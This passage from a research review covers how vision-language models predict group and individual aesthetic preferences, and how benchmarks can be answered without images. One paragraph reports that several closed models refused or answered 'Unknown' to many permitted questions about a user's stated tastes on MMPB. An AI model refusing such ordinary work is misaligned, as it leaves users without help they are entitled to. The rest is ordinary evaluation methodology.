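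A model may have information about a group that doesn't appear in its answers when it plays a member of that group. Chen found that models could estimate how blur and optical illusions affect people, even though these had little or no effect on the models' own answers. This suggests that the museum should ask the model how older visitors would rate the poster instead of telling it to answer as an older visitor.

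Ridoy and colleagues tried a similar approach, asking six models how pleasant an image would make an adult aged 60 or older feel. No model's fidelity clearly improved. Researchers have described the effects of blur in general terms, but few people have written down how older adults feel about a particular image. That might explain why the two studies' results differ, though neither study tested it. The corrections Ridoy and colleagues tried include giving a model human ratings of other images.

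### Only 25 older people rated pleasantness

The study's main weakness is that it had few older raters. Only 41 of the 822 people were 60 or over, and only 25 of those rated pleasantness. They came from an online sample in the United States, and none was older than 74. The study also compared people of different ages at a single point in time, so it can't separate the effects of ageing from differences between generations.

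The low fidelity scores don't depend on any one older rater. When the researchers removed each older rater in turn, the best model's score stayed between 0.083 and 0.102. They also estimated the human age effect in ten ways, and the median model never scored above 0.05. One of these estimates compared people over 50 with younger people, which raised the number of older raters to 78 and gave a median score of 0.003.

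The researchers simulated models of known fidelity to estimate how reliably the study could detect it. The result depends on how tastes change with age. If tastes change gradually, the study had a 92 per cent chance of detecting a fidelity of 0.20, but only a 41 per cent chance of detecting 0.10. It could therefore have missed weak knowledge of age differences.

If tastes stayed constant until 60 and then changed abruptly, even a perfect model would score only about 0.10 on the main method, much like the best real model. The researchers reply that such a change would produce much smaller age effects than they found, with a standard deviation across images of 0.016 instead of 0.106. An abrupt change is therefore unlikely to explain most of the data, though some images could still follow that pattern.

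The evidence for low fidelity is therefore stronger than the evidence about what older people like. Estimating older people's preferences precisely would require many more older raters.

### Ratings of beauty and emotion

Age is only one of the attributes people put in a persona prompt. *AesBiasBench* also covers gender and education, using 31,220 photos that 438 people had rated. Its researchers gave 19 VLMs three tasks:

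- Aesthetic perception concerns technical quality, such as sharpness and lighting. The model answers "positive", "normal" or "negative".
- Aesthetic assessment concerns overall appeal, such as composition, with the same three answers.
- Aesthetic empathy concerns emotion. The model chooses one of eight answers, such as "awe", "sadness" or "fear".

The models answered each question first with no identity stated and then as a member of each group (for example, "As a female"). The benchmark has two measures of how much the answers vary between groups and a third that compares the answers with human ratings.

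The first measure is identity frequency disparity (IFD). It compares how often a model gives each answer as a member of one group, *p*(group), with how often it gives that answer across all groups in the category, *p*(all):

IFD = Σ |*p*(group) − *p*(all)| / (number of categories × number of possible answers)

The sum covers every group and every answer. Suppose a model calls 50 per cent of photos positive, 30 per cent normal and 20 per cent negative when it answers as a woman, and 40, 40 and 20 per cent when it answers as a man. The overall shares are 45, 35 and 20 per cent. Each gender's shares differ from these by 0.05 for positive and for normal, so the differences add up to 0.20. With one category and three possible answers, the IFD is 0.20/3, or about 0.07. Since the formula doesn't divide by the number of groups, a category with five age groups can add more to the score than one with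 two genders.

The second measure, normalized representation disparity (NRD), looks at types of image separately, such as portraits and night scenes. For each answer and image type, *q* is the share of those answers that the model gave as a member of one group. With *n* groups, equal treatment would make every share 1/*n*:

NRD = average over answers of √[(1/*n*) × Σ (*q* − 1/*n*)²]

The sum covers all groups and image types. If a model chooses "fear" for night scenes 30 times as a woman and 10 times as a man, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25. For that one answer and image type, the result is:

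√[½ × (0.25² + 0.25²)] = 0.25

Rare answers can inflate NRD, just as rare jobs inflated the story scores in the tests with user photos.

Like the scores in those tests, IFD and NRD are zero when a model ignores identity, and they count every difference between groups as bias, even one that real people show. They therefore measure how much a model's answers change with identity, not whether those answers are wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose "fear" more often when answering as a woman, a younger person or someone with less education. That could be a stereotype or a correct prediction, and neither score distinguishes between the two.

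The third measure, the aesthetic alignment score (AAS), brings in the human ratings. It starts from the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS), which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they match. The similarity *S* between a model's answers and a group's is 1 − JS, and the score compares that with the average similarity for all groups in the category:

AAS(group) = *S*(group) − average *S*

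If a model's similarity is 0.80 for women and 0.76 for men, the groups' scores are +0.02 and −0.02. The score shows which group a model matches best, even if it matches every group badly. It doesn't measure fidelity, because it doesn't compare the change in a model's answers with the difference between the groups.

### What stating an identity did

With no identity in the prompt, 17 of the 19 models gave ratings closer to women's than to men's on all three tasks. For overall appeal, 17 models' ratings were closest to those of people aged 22 to 25, and 17 were closest to those of people with a university education. The paper doesn't report how many raters each group had. A larger group has a steadier average, which may be easier to match, so these results don't prove that the models' ratings reflect the tastes of young female graduates.

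When the prompt stated an identity, most models' answers were still closer to women's on technical quality and appeal. On emotion, the pattern reversed, and 17 models' answers were now closer to men's.

The published changes in similarity point mainly to worse predictions of women's emotional reactions to photos, rather than better predictions of men's. Across the 15 models listed, stating a gender raised the similarity to men's ratings by only about 0.01 on average and lowered the similarity to women's by about 0.07. Similarity to women's ratings fell in 13 of the 15 models. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the largest drop, at 0.378, while its similarity to men's ratings rose by only 0.027. The older persona similarly made models worse at predicting older people's reactions.

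### Do larger models do better?

The two studies appear to disagree about model size. *AesBiasBench* found that the IFD of the InternVL2.5 models fell steadily as they grew from 1 to 38 billion parameters, and concludes that larger models are fairer. Ridoy and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen3-VL and found that the larger models responded more strongly to the persona. The older persona's ratings were lower than the young persona's by 0.020 points with 8 billion parameters, 0.219 with 32 billion and 0.226 with 235 billion. The share of the older persona's descriptions that contained words about memory rose from 7.4 to 63.8 and then 72.0 per cent.

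The studies used different models, attributes and scales, so both trends could be correct. Part of the conflict may also come from IFD pooling all the images before comparing groups, which can make opposite differences cancel out. If a model gives positive answers for 30 more landscapes and 30 fewer portraits when it answers as a woman, its total number of positive answers and its IFD stay the same.

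NRD is less likely to mislead in this way because it separates image types. *AesBiasBench* also tested InternVL2.5 on LAPIS, a set of 11,723 artworks, where the two measures give different results.

| InternVL2.5 size | IFD | NRD, age | NRD, gender | NRD, education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.465 | 0.530 | 0.648 | 0.509 |
| 4 billion | 0.444 | 0.154 | 0.303 | 0.226 |
| 8 billion | 0.356 | 0.076 | 0.318 | 0.135 |
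| 26 billion | 0.286 | 0.126 | 0.225 | 0.204 |
| 38 billion | 0.202 | 0.336 | 0.468 | 0.484 |

IFD falls with each step up in model size, but all three NRD scores rise again in the largest model. That model may distinguish between groups more sharply on particular kinds of art, even though its overall totals look more equal.

Neither trend shows whether larger models predict groups' reactions more accurately. *AesBiasBench* reports that larger models align more closely with human preferences, but its results on art don't improve steadily with model size. When the prompt stated no identity, the score for the best-matched education group was 0.815 for the 2-billion-parameter model, 0.595 for the 8-billion model and 0.818 for the 38-billion model.

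In the Qwen3-VL comparison, which tests accuracy more directly, fidelity was 0.001, 0.002 and 0.072 from the smallest model to the largest, and none of these scores was reliably different from zero. A newer model can also stereotype less without being much more accurate. Gemma 3 27B used words about memory in 88.0 per cent of its descriptions as an older person and the later Gemma 4 31B did so in 22.7 per cent, but their fidelity scores were only 0.009 and 0.042.

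## When popular taste replaces one person's taste

A user who has said what she likes doesn't want a group's typical reaction, unlike a museum asking about its older visitors. If her profile says she prefers mountain treks and a VLM still recommends the beach, the model has replaced her taste with popular taste. A model can make this error without considering age, gender or race, by giving everyone the answer that suits most people.

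Developers train models on people's pooled judgements of answers, which is one likely source of popular defaults. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of 60 per cent of people preferring direct answers and 40 per cent wanting caveats. A model trained on the average will be direct with everyone. The mismatch grows with the number of preferences. If a model follows the majority on three unrelated 60/40 choices, its answers will match all three preferences for only about 22 per cent of users (0.6³ ≈ 0.22), and none for about 6 per cent. This could explain why a model has a popular default, but not why it would keep that default after a user has stated a different preference.

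### Questions about a stated taste

*MMPB* has 10,017 image-question pairs about 111 people, animals, objects and fictional characters. About half the pairs concern the tastes of 50 people. The researchers gave each person likes and dislikes drawn at random from lists of keywords about entertainment, travel, lifestyle, shopping and fashion. Annotators then fixed contradictions, such as liking yoga but disliking stretching. One person likes wildlife safaris and hot air balloon rides but dislikes food tours. Because the tastes are random, guessing them from a person's appearance doesn't help a model.

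Three quarters of the preference questions ask whether an image has anything to do with the person's written likes or dislikes. The rest have four options and ask, for example, which activity the person would enjoy most in the place shown. Of the three wrong options, one suits only the person and two suit only the picture. If the person likes yoga and independent films, and the picture shows a sofa facing a television, "yoga" would suit only the person and "watching football" would suit only the picture. The correct answer, "watching an independent film", would suit both.

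The researchers tested 23 VLMs, the newest of them from early 2025. The open models answered 52.8 per cent of the preference questions correctly on average. That is not much better than guessing, which would score about 44 per cent:

(3,750 × 0.5 + 1,250 × 0.25) / 5,000 ≈ 0.44

The same models scored 74.3 per cent on recognising a person they had been introduced to. Human participants got 92.1 per cent right on a sample of the whole benchmark. Models that did well on general tests of vision and reasoning also tended to do well on recognition, but not on preferences.

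Closed models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged only 37.0 per cent on preferences. This is below the guessing rate, which suggests that poor inference wasn't the only cause. Refusals explain a large part of the low score. Some models replied "Unknown" or declined to discuss the person. One model gave such answers to 2,237 of the 7,501 questions about people, including those about recognition. Gemini was the only closed model family that didn't do this.

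### Reminders, reasoning and examples

The simplest remedy would be to tell the model to pay attention to the profile. The *MMPB* researchers compared a plain question with four other prompts:

- A reminder that the answer should fit the person's appearance and stated preferences.
- A request to think step by step.
- Worked examples about another person, who likes yoga and skydiving. For a picture of a mat the right answer is yoga, and for an airport it is a skydiving trip.
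- The same examples with the reasoning written out.

None of them made a statistically significant difference overall. The reminder gave the best results when the image related to the person, but slightly worse ones when it didn't, perhaps because it led models to connect every image to the person. Step-by-step reasoning and both sets of examples did worse than the plain question when the image related to the person, and on the four-option questions. The airport example may be unhelpful because it encourages a model to link a picture to a person's hobby on little evidence.

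Models also became worse at recalling the profile as a conversation went on. When the researchers inserted ten turns of unrelated chat between the profile and the question, the open models' average score on preferences fell to 46.0 per cent, about the level of guessing. In a further test, six models most often failed to recall information near the middle of the conversation, and the reminder didn't prevent this. Chat about related subjects, such as music, had a smaller effect.

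*Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) reports a similar weakness in text-only models. Even capable ones followed a user's preferences less well as the conversation grew longer and the user expressed those preferences less directly.

These scores show that models often failed to apply a stated taste, but not what they used instead. A model could answer wrongly because it defaulted to popular taste, misread the picture or lost track of the profile. Telling these causes apart requires a measure that accounts for which wrong answer the model gave.

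### Measuring preference collapse

Lyu, Zhang and van de Weijer (2026) propose such a measure in *PrefMoE*, which has also appeared under the title *Group Preference Collapse in Personalized Multimodal Large Language Models*. Preference collapse means wrongly attributing to a user a preference more popular than their own. The "group" is the whole set of users, not people of one age or gender.

They used *MMPB*'s 50 people and a reorganised version of its questions, called MMPB-Clean, which is meant to offer fewer shortcuts. The measure covers yes/no questions about things outside the user's preferences, so the right answer is always that the user doesn't have this preference:

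collapse = (1/|*O*|) × Σ *ŷ* × 1[pop(*p*) > pop(*p\**)]

Here *O* is the set of these questions, and |*O*| is how many there are. For each question, *ŷ* is 1 if the model answers that the user likes the thing in the picture and 0 if it doesn't. The popularity of that thing, pop(*p*), is the number of the 50 users whose profiles include it, and pop(*p\**) is the same count for the user's own preference in that domain. The last term is 1 if the thing is more popular than the user's own preference and 0 otherwise.

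Suppose a user's travel preference is mountain treks, which 4 of the 50 users share, and a model answers questions about four other kinds of trip.

| Picture | Users who like it | Model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach resort | 12 | Likes it | Collapse error |
| Cave | 2 | Likes it | Ordinary error |
| Cruise ship | 9 | Doesn't like it | Correct |
| Museum | 7 | Doesn't like it | Correct |

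The model made two mistakes, but only the beach resort is more popular than treks, so the collapse rate is one in four. If the model also denied that the user likes treks, that would be another ordinary error and wouldn't change the rate, which covers only things outside the user's preferences.

Models with similar accuracy can have very different collapse rates. Two of the systems that Lyu and colleagues tested, TG-LLaVA and LOVA3, had overall accuracies of 54.1 and 53.3 per cent, but their collapse rates were 23.3 and 42.9 per cent.

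### Rates before and after fine-tuning

The next table gives results for models that had the user's profile and preferences in the prompt but no earlier conversation. The "before" columns show models with no extra training on these users. The "after" columns show models after full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's parameters, on other questions about the same users.

| Model | Collapse before | Collapse after | Preference accuracy before | Preference accuracy after |
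|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 62.3% | 34.3% | 33.9% | 44.1% |
| LLaVA-OV-72B | 53.0% | 31.5% | 48.0% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 58.9% | 45.2% | 45.3% | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.8% | 65.3% | 40.0% | 30.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 57.1% | 48.0% | 43.3% | 54.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 50.2% | 40.2% | 46.0% | 59.5% |

Before fine-tuning, larger models attributed a more popular taste to the user less often, but even the best of them did so in half of the cases. Fine-tuning usually lowered the rate, though it remained at about 30 to 50 per cent in most models. It didn't help Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose accuracy also fell by about ten points. Lyu and colleagues' training method, PrefMoE, lowered the rate further.

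The measure uses fewer questions than the size of the benchmark suggests. Almost all the published rates are multiples of 1/219, which implies that *O* contains 219 questions. A rate near 50 per cent is then uncertain by about 7 points in either direction, and the rise from 64.8 to 65.3 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B is equivalent to a change of one question.

### Is popularity the cause?

Lyu and colleagues interpret the rates as a drift towards the tastes of the majority, but models without fine-tuning can't be drifting towards the majority that the formula uses. The formula counts popularity among 50 invented people with randomly assigned tastes, and a model that has seen only one profile can't know what the other 49 contain. It might favour things that are popular in the real world, but the formula doesn't measure that.

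A simpler explanation is that the models say "yes" too readily. The highest rate in the study was 78.5 per cent, so at least that share of the 219 questions must concern something more popular than the user's own preference. A model that paid no attention to popularity and said "yes" to 80 per cent of the questions at random would therefore score at least 63 per cent on average:

0.80 × 0.785 ≈ 0.63

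LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 62.3 per cent. The breakdown by popularity also fits this explanation. Before fine-tuning, the model's collapse rate was 60.2 per cent for things that four or fewer users liked and 67.6 per cent for things that nine or more liked. Popularity seems to make some difference, but the model attributed rare tastes to the wrong people almost as often as common ones. Part of the rise comes from the measure itself, because a rare taste is less likely to be more popular than the user's own.

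Drift is more plausible after fine-tuning, when a model has trained on all the users' answers and could have learned which ones are often right. A fine-tuned model answered 50 per cent of questions about common preferences correctly, but only 28 per cent of those about rare ones. We would expect this gap if the training led the model to favour common tastes over unusual ones. Of its errors on rare preferences, 84 per cent counted as collapse, but this is weaker evidence, since almost any wrong answer about a person with a rare taste will be a more popular one.

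The researchers also had people check 20 errors, and their verdicts matched the automatic classification every time. That supports the way the formula sorts errors but doesn't show what caused them. A more direct test would compare how often a model wrongly says "yes" to things that are more popular than the user's own preference and to things that are less popular.

A wrong "yes" can also be reasonable. The correct answer is "no" if the relevant part of the profile doesn't include the thing in the picture, but a real person who lists mountain treks may also enjoy beaches. When a profile doesn't mention something, the person is more likely to enjoy it if it's popular. The error is clearer when the user has listed the thing as a dislike or has to choose between two options.

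The collapse rates therefore show that models often attribute tastes to users that the users' profiles don't support, but they are weaker evidence that popular taste is the reason. The rates don't suggest a gender stereotype either, since the fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B had almost the same rate for the 28 men (33.9 per cent) as for the 22 women (34.7 per cent).

### Unusual tastes that models followed

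If popular taste regularly overrides what users say, models should do worse when a user wants something unusual. *A Dataset for Dynamic Human Preferences for Vision Language Models* (Gao, Hadfield-Menell and Ma, 2026) tested this with questions that state a preference and offer four possible actions. For example, a user might want a bookshelf arranged by colour when others would arrange it alphabetically.

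Their design has four categories, which combine a typical or atypical preference with a low or high need to look at the image. GPT-5 mini wrote the questions. In a second version, every question has a high need for the image, because the options refer to lettered boxes that mark objects in it. Five people answered each question, and the researchers kept only the questions on which a majority agreed. This left 76 questions without boxes and 36 with them.

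| Model | Boxes, typical | Boxes, atypical | No boxes, typical | No boxes, atypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 68.8% | 100.0% | 91.9% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 75.0% | 100.0% | 91.9% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 75.0% | 85.0% | 91.9% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.8% | 80.0% | 86.5% | 92.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 68.8% | 60.0% | 75.7% | 84.6% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 56.3% | 40.0% | 40.5% | 46.2% |

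With boxes, the four stronger models did better on atypical preferences than on typical ones, the opposite of what we would expect if they defaulted to popular taste. Only the two weakest models did worse on atypical preferences. Without boxes, the differences were mostly small.

Judging by the percentages, the boxed set has 16 typical and 20 atypical questions, so GPT-4.1 made five mistakes, all on typical preferences. If five mistakes fell at random among the 36 questions, they would all land on typical ones about once in 86 times. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a few confusing questions may be responsible, since none of the six models got more than 12 of the 16 typical questions right. GPT-5 mini's score calls for extra caution because that model wrote the questions.

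Gao and colleagues suggest that the atypical questions were easier. The preferences and options in these questions tended to be more contrived and detailed, so the right answer stood out without much reasoning or attention to the image. For instance, only one option may match a request to sort books by the colour of their spines. Participants' difficulty ratings, on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult), partly support this. Without boxes, they rated typical questions 1.54 and atypical ones 1.42. With boxes, where the models' scores differed most, the ratings were almost equal, at 1.48 and 1.44. But questions that are equally easy for people can still differ in difficulty for a model.

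The study also gives models an easier task than the one behind the collapse rates. It states one relevant preference alongside the question, whereas Lyu and colleagues' models had to find the relevant part of a long profile and then reject a plausible alternative. The wrong options in an atypical question also may not include the popular choice, so a model may have had little chance to pick it. The results show that strong models can follow an unusual preference when the user states it clearly. To find out whether popular taste still influences their answers, researchers would need to change only the preference and keep the picture and options the same.

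### Inferring taste from liked and disliked images

Users often show what they like instead of describing it, so a model has to work out what the liked images have in common and apply that to a new one. Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested both people and models on this task in *PrefGen*. Each participant saw several images a user had liked and several the user had disliked, then chose which of two new images the user would prefer. Guessing would be right half the time.

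Some of the users were real people from Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset in which people judged AI-generated images. The others were simulated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which followed a list of about 50 liked and disliked attributes for each user, such as pastel colours or Cubism.

| Who predicted | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Ten human experts | 57.61% | 98.67% |
| PrefDisc, a VLM trained for this task | 53.13% | 98.67% |
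| ViPer's scoring model | 52.74% | 81.62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.97% | 90.44% |

Mo and colleagues describe PrefDisc as on par with the experts on real users, but the experts beat guessing by 7.6 points and PrefDisc by only 3.1. Claude did no better than guessing. None of the predictors did well, which suggests that a few images contained little usable information about these users' next choices, or that the choices were inconsistent.

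The near-perfect scores on simulated users are weak evidence that a model can predict real people's taste. A simulated user applies a fixed list of attributes to every image, so its choices form a pattern that both experts and models can detect. PrefDisc was trained on other simulated users of the same kind, and it lost almost all of its advantage when it predicted real people's choices.

Even the real-user test may underrepresent unusual tastes. The researchers removed images that scored poorly on a model of general human preferences, then discarded about a tenth of the remaining samples by hand because the preferences seemed unclear or inconsistent. Some of the discarded samples may have come from people who liked things most others didn't.

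More recent work suggests that experts are not the upper limit. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (2026), a language model interviewed people about their taste, and the system searched for image features that predicted each person's ratings. It predicted those ratings better than other people did, especially for images the person rated highly. The researchers suggest that such a system may predict a person's current taste better than that person's future self could, because taste changes over time. These changes could also help explain the low scores on Pick-a-Pic, though the two studies used different tasks. The researchers caution that their results may not extend to other populations, cultures or kinds of image, and that people can't put all of their taste into words.

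A prediction can also be fitted to one person without an interview. *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* (2026) describes a method that leaves the VLM unchanged and runs a linear regression on its internal numbers to predict each user's scores. The VLM supplies information about features such as lighting and colour, and the regression learns how much each feature matters to that user. If a prompt instead includes a few images the user liked, the model has to work out how much each feature matters as it answers.

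Outside the laboratory, evidence about a user's taste is usually scattered. In *SocialPersona*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had VLMs infer people's interests from the text and images they had posted on social media over time. The models could identify broad areas of interest but did worse on specific and recent ones, and worse still when they had to use their inferences in a conversation. A model could therefore learn from a user's posts that she loves travelling, but still have to rely mostly on popular taste when she asks whether to book a trek or a beach holiday.

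## Finding questions that can be answered without the image

A VLM that recommends a trek to a user whose album is full of mountains may have guessed without using the album, either from the wording of the options or because "trek" is the right answer to most of the questions in the test. A benchmark score counts such guesses as successes, so researchers need to know which questions a model can answer without the image. They developed most of their methods on questions about objects, rooms and traffic accidents, but the methods need only questions with known answers, so they also work for questions about taste.

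### Blind tests

The usual check is a blind test, which gives a model the question without the image to see how often it is still right. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, ran this test with five models on 18 widely used benchmarks. Without the images, the models averaged 51.2 per cent on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about charts, diagrams and photos, and 66.7 per cent on AI2D, which asks about science diagrams.

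A model's score without the images should be compared with the score it would get by guessing. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports that four leading models from 2025 kept 70 to 80 per cent of their usual accuracy on six benchmarks when the images were missing. Guessing explains part of this. If a model scores 70 per cent on yes/no questions with the image and guesses at random without it, it will score about 50 per cent, which is about 71 per cent of its usual accuracy. One of the six benchmarks consists entirely of yes/no questions.

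A blind test may miss some of the questions a model can answer without the image if the prompt says that the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 was less accurate on three benchmarks when the prompt mentioned the missing image and asked for a best guess than when they left the image out without comment. When the prompt didn't mention it, models often described a picture that didn't exist and answered from that description.

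Researchers can also remove other parts of the question to find where the clue is. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) compares four versions of each multiple-choice question: the complete one, one without the question text, one without the image, and one with only the answer options. If a model does as well with only the options as with the complete version, the options reveal the answer, perhaps because the correct one is usually the longest.

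If a model answers a question correctly without the image, the question is poor evidence of visual ability, because a model could get it right without looking. The correct answer doesn't prove that the model ignores the image when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that nobody can tell this from the answer alone, and infers it by comparing a model's responses with and without the image.

### Knowledge and patterns

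A blind test measures what a model can already guess without the image, but not what it could learn to guess from patterns in the benchmark. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines what a model could learn this way, and divides shortcuts that don't need the image into two kinds.

Knowledge-based shortcuts use what a model learned in its original training. For example, a model can estimate the height of a refrigerator in a video because it has learned how tall refrigerators usually are. Statistical shortcuts use regularities in the benchmark's own questions and answers. In VSI-Bench, which asks about videos of rooms, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". CV-Bench asks which of two objects in a picture is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and bookcases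 are never the closer object in the 42 questions that mention them.

The correct answer to counting questions in VSI-Bench is often "2". A model that has never seen the benchmark hasn't learned this pattern, so its blind score may be misleadingly low. After training on a few thousand similar questions, it could learn to answer "2" more often without getting any better at counting. A preference benchmark in which "beach" is usually the right answer for older users would have the same weakness.

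### The Test-set Stress-Test

Brown and colleagues look for such patterns by deliberately training a model on the test. Their Test-set Stress-Test has five steps:

1. Split the questions at random into five equal groups, called folds.
2. Train a text-only model on the questions, options and correct answers in four of the folds.
3. Have it answer the questions in the remaining fold, which it hasn't seen.
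4. Repeat this four times with a different fold left out, then average the scores.
5. Subtract the score that the same model got before any training.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 counting questions and the answer to 55 of them is "2". A text-only model gets 25 right before it is trained on any of them. After training on 80 of the questions, it answers "2" every time and gets about 11 of the other 20 right. Over five rounds, with a different 20 held out each time, it gets 55 of the 100 right, a gain of 30 points. The model is never scored on questions it trained on, so it must have learned something the questions have in common rather than memorised their answers.

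The researchers used Qwen2-7B, a small language model. On multiple-choice questions, its score is the probability it gives the correct option, and on numerical questions it gets partial credit for coming close.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
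| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(The gains come from unrounded scores.)

The two benchmarks with large gains use questions generated from templates, which makes regularities likely. MMMU's questions don't come from templates, and training on their text produced almost no gain. Yet GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, answered 52.3 per cent of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Its success therefore seems to come mostly from what it learned in training, and its training data may have included MMMU's questions, which are public.

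The stress test reveals a difference between MMStar and VSI-Bench that a blind test without training would miss. MMStar was filtered to remove questions that language models could answer without the image. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored about the same on both benchmarks, with 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions. After training, its score rose by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions.

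The exact gains depend on the set-up. On CV-Bench, the gain ranged from about 13 to 18 points when the researchers reran the test or changed how they scored unclear answers. Random folds can put questions about the same room in both the training and test sets, which might let the model learn facts about that room. Keeping each room's questions in the same fold lowered the VSI-Bench gain only slightly, to 17.0 points. A small gain doesn't prove that a benchmark's questions require the image, since a stronger model might find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed.

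### Training on similar questions

Developers don't normally train a model on the answers to the test used to evaluate it. But they often train it on other questions made in the same way to improve its score, and the model can learn the same patterns from those questions.

Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 questions about other rooms using VSI-Bench's templates and trained the VLM LLaVA-Video-7B on them. Its score on VSI-Bench rose from 36.7 to 57.1 with the video and almost as much without it, from 25.9 to 44.7. Most of the improvement therefore seems not to come from better spatial understanding.

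Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from the public training set of a chest X-ray benchmark, with all the images removed. On the benchmark's held-out questions, it beat every leading VLM they compared it with, and scored more than 10 per cent higher than radiologists on average. The model can't receive an X-ray, so its first place is better evidence that the questions can be answered without one than that the model can make diagnoses.

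### Iterative Bias Pruning

The stress test also gives each question a bias score, which is how well the trained text-only model did on that question when it was in the left-out fold. A designer can use these scores to decide which questions to rewrite or drop. Brown and colleagues automate the dropping with a procedure called Iterative Bias Pruning. It removes a small batch of the highest-scoring questions, reruns the test on the rest, and repeats until it has removed a set number of questions or no remaining score is above a chosen limit.

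Rerunning the test matters because removing questions can create new patterns. Suppose the answer is "2" for 60 of 100 counting questions and "3" for the other 40. A filter that removes 50 of the "2" questions at once leaves 50 questions, of which 40 have the answer "3". Always guessing the most common answer would then be right 80 per cent of the time instead of 60. Removing questions in small batches and rerunning the test after each one would reveal when "2" stopped being the best guess.

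The procedure adapts AFLite, a form of adversarial filtering, which uses models to remove questions whose answers are too easy to predict. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced AFLite for a text-only test of common sense. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) found that it could remove questions with misleading patterns that nobody had identified beforehand. AFLite's models usually receive the complete question, so the method may also discard questions that are easy for good reasons. Brown and colleagues' models receive only the text, so a high score means that the answer can be predicted without the image.

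### Comparing pruning with random removal

To judge whether pruning works, Brown and colleagues measured the gap between a model's score with vision and its blind score. A wider gap means more of the score depends on the image. But any smaller set of questions could have a different gap by chance, so they also removed the same share of questions at random. The table gives the results for LLaVA-Video-7B after training on similar questions.

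| Method | Questions removed | Gap | Gap after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 12.4 | – |
| Pruning within each answer format | 19.5% | 12.4 | 12.2 |
| Pruning within each type of question | 54% | 14.1 to 14.7 | 12.2 to 12.4 |
| Hand-written filters | 54% | 16.7 | 12.4 |

Removing questions at random left the gap almost unchanged, so the wider gaps in the last two rows depend on which questions were removed. The lighter pruning in the second row did not widen the gap, although it lowered the average bias score.

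Pruning should make little difference on MMMU, where the stress test had found few patterns. After the researchers removed 100 questions, the gap for another model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points. When they removed 100 questions at random, repeating this 1,000 times, the gap ranged from 4.6 to 8.8 points, so the rise could easily be chance. This is a weak check, however, because the same model's gap hardly changed on the filtered version of VSI-Bench either.

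The hand-written filters did better than the automatic procedure. They used simple facts about the answers, such as how often an option was correct or how close an object's size was to the average for its kind. Dishwashers, for example, average 90.4 centimetres on their longest side, with a standard deviation of only 3.4, so a model can answer a question about a dishwasher's size without seeing it. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, and the researchers released the remaining 2,362 as VSI-Bench-Debiased.

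On this smaller set, the trained model's blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with vision fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The blind score was bound to fall somewhat because the filters targeted questions with predictable answers, so the effect of training is more informative. On the full benchmark, training on similar questions had raised the blind score by 92 per cent as much as the score with vision. On the filtered set, the figure was 67 per cent (11.7 points against 17.4). The filtered set is better, but a model can still learn a good deal about its answers without watching the videos.

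The improvement also depends on the model. The gap widened by 4.3 points for the trained LLaVA-Video-7B and by 6.8 for Cambrian-S, the two models with the highest blind scores on the original benchmark. The change was smaller for five others, from −0.5 to +2.2 points, because they hadn't learned the patterns that the filters removed.

### A shortcut score for each question

Removing every question that a model can answer without seeing the image or video may discard useful ones, because the text can make an answer likely while the visual input makes it nearly certain. In *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues (2026) work with multiple-choice questions about videos of traffic accidents. They try to keep such useful questions by measuring both how well models guess without the video and how much the video helps.

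Their shortcut score for a question *q* is

S(*q*) = T(*q*) − V(*q*)

T(*q*) measures how confidently text-only models give the right answer, and is the average of the models' scores. A model scores 0 if it answers wrongly and 1 − *H*/ln *K* if it answers correctly, where *K* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy of its answer, which is higher when the model spreads its probability more evenly over the options. A correct answer scores 1 if the model is completely certain and close to 0 if it is guessing.

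V(*q*) measures how much the video helps VLMs. For each model, the researchers take the probability of the right answer with the video, subtract the probability without it, and divide the difference by 1 − 1/*K*. V(*q*) is again the average over the models.

Suppose three text-only models answer a question with four options. The first assigns the correct option a probability of 85 per cent and each of the others 5 per cent, which contributes 0.58. The second assigns the correct option 70 per cent and each of the others 10 per cent, which contributes 0.32. The third answers incorrectly.

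T(*q*) = (0.58 + 0.32 + 0) / 3 = 0.30

The video raises the probability of the right answer from 0.60 to 0.66 in one VLM and from 0.50 to 0.53 in another.

V(*q*) = (0.06/0.75 + 0.03/0.75) / 2 = 0.06

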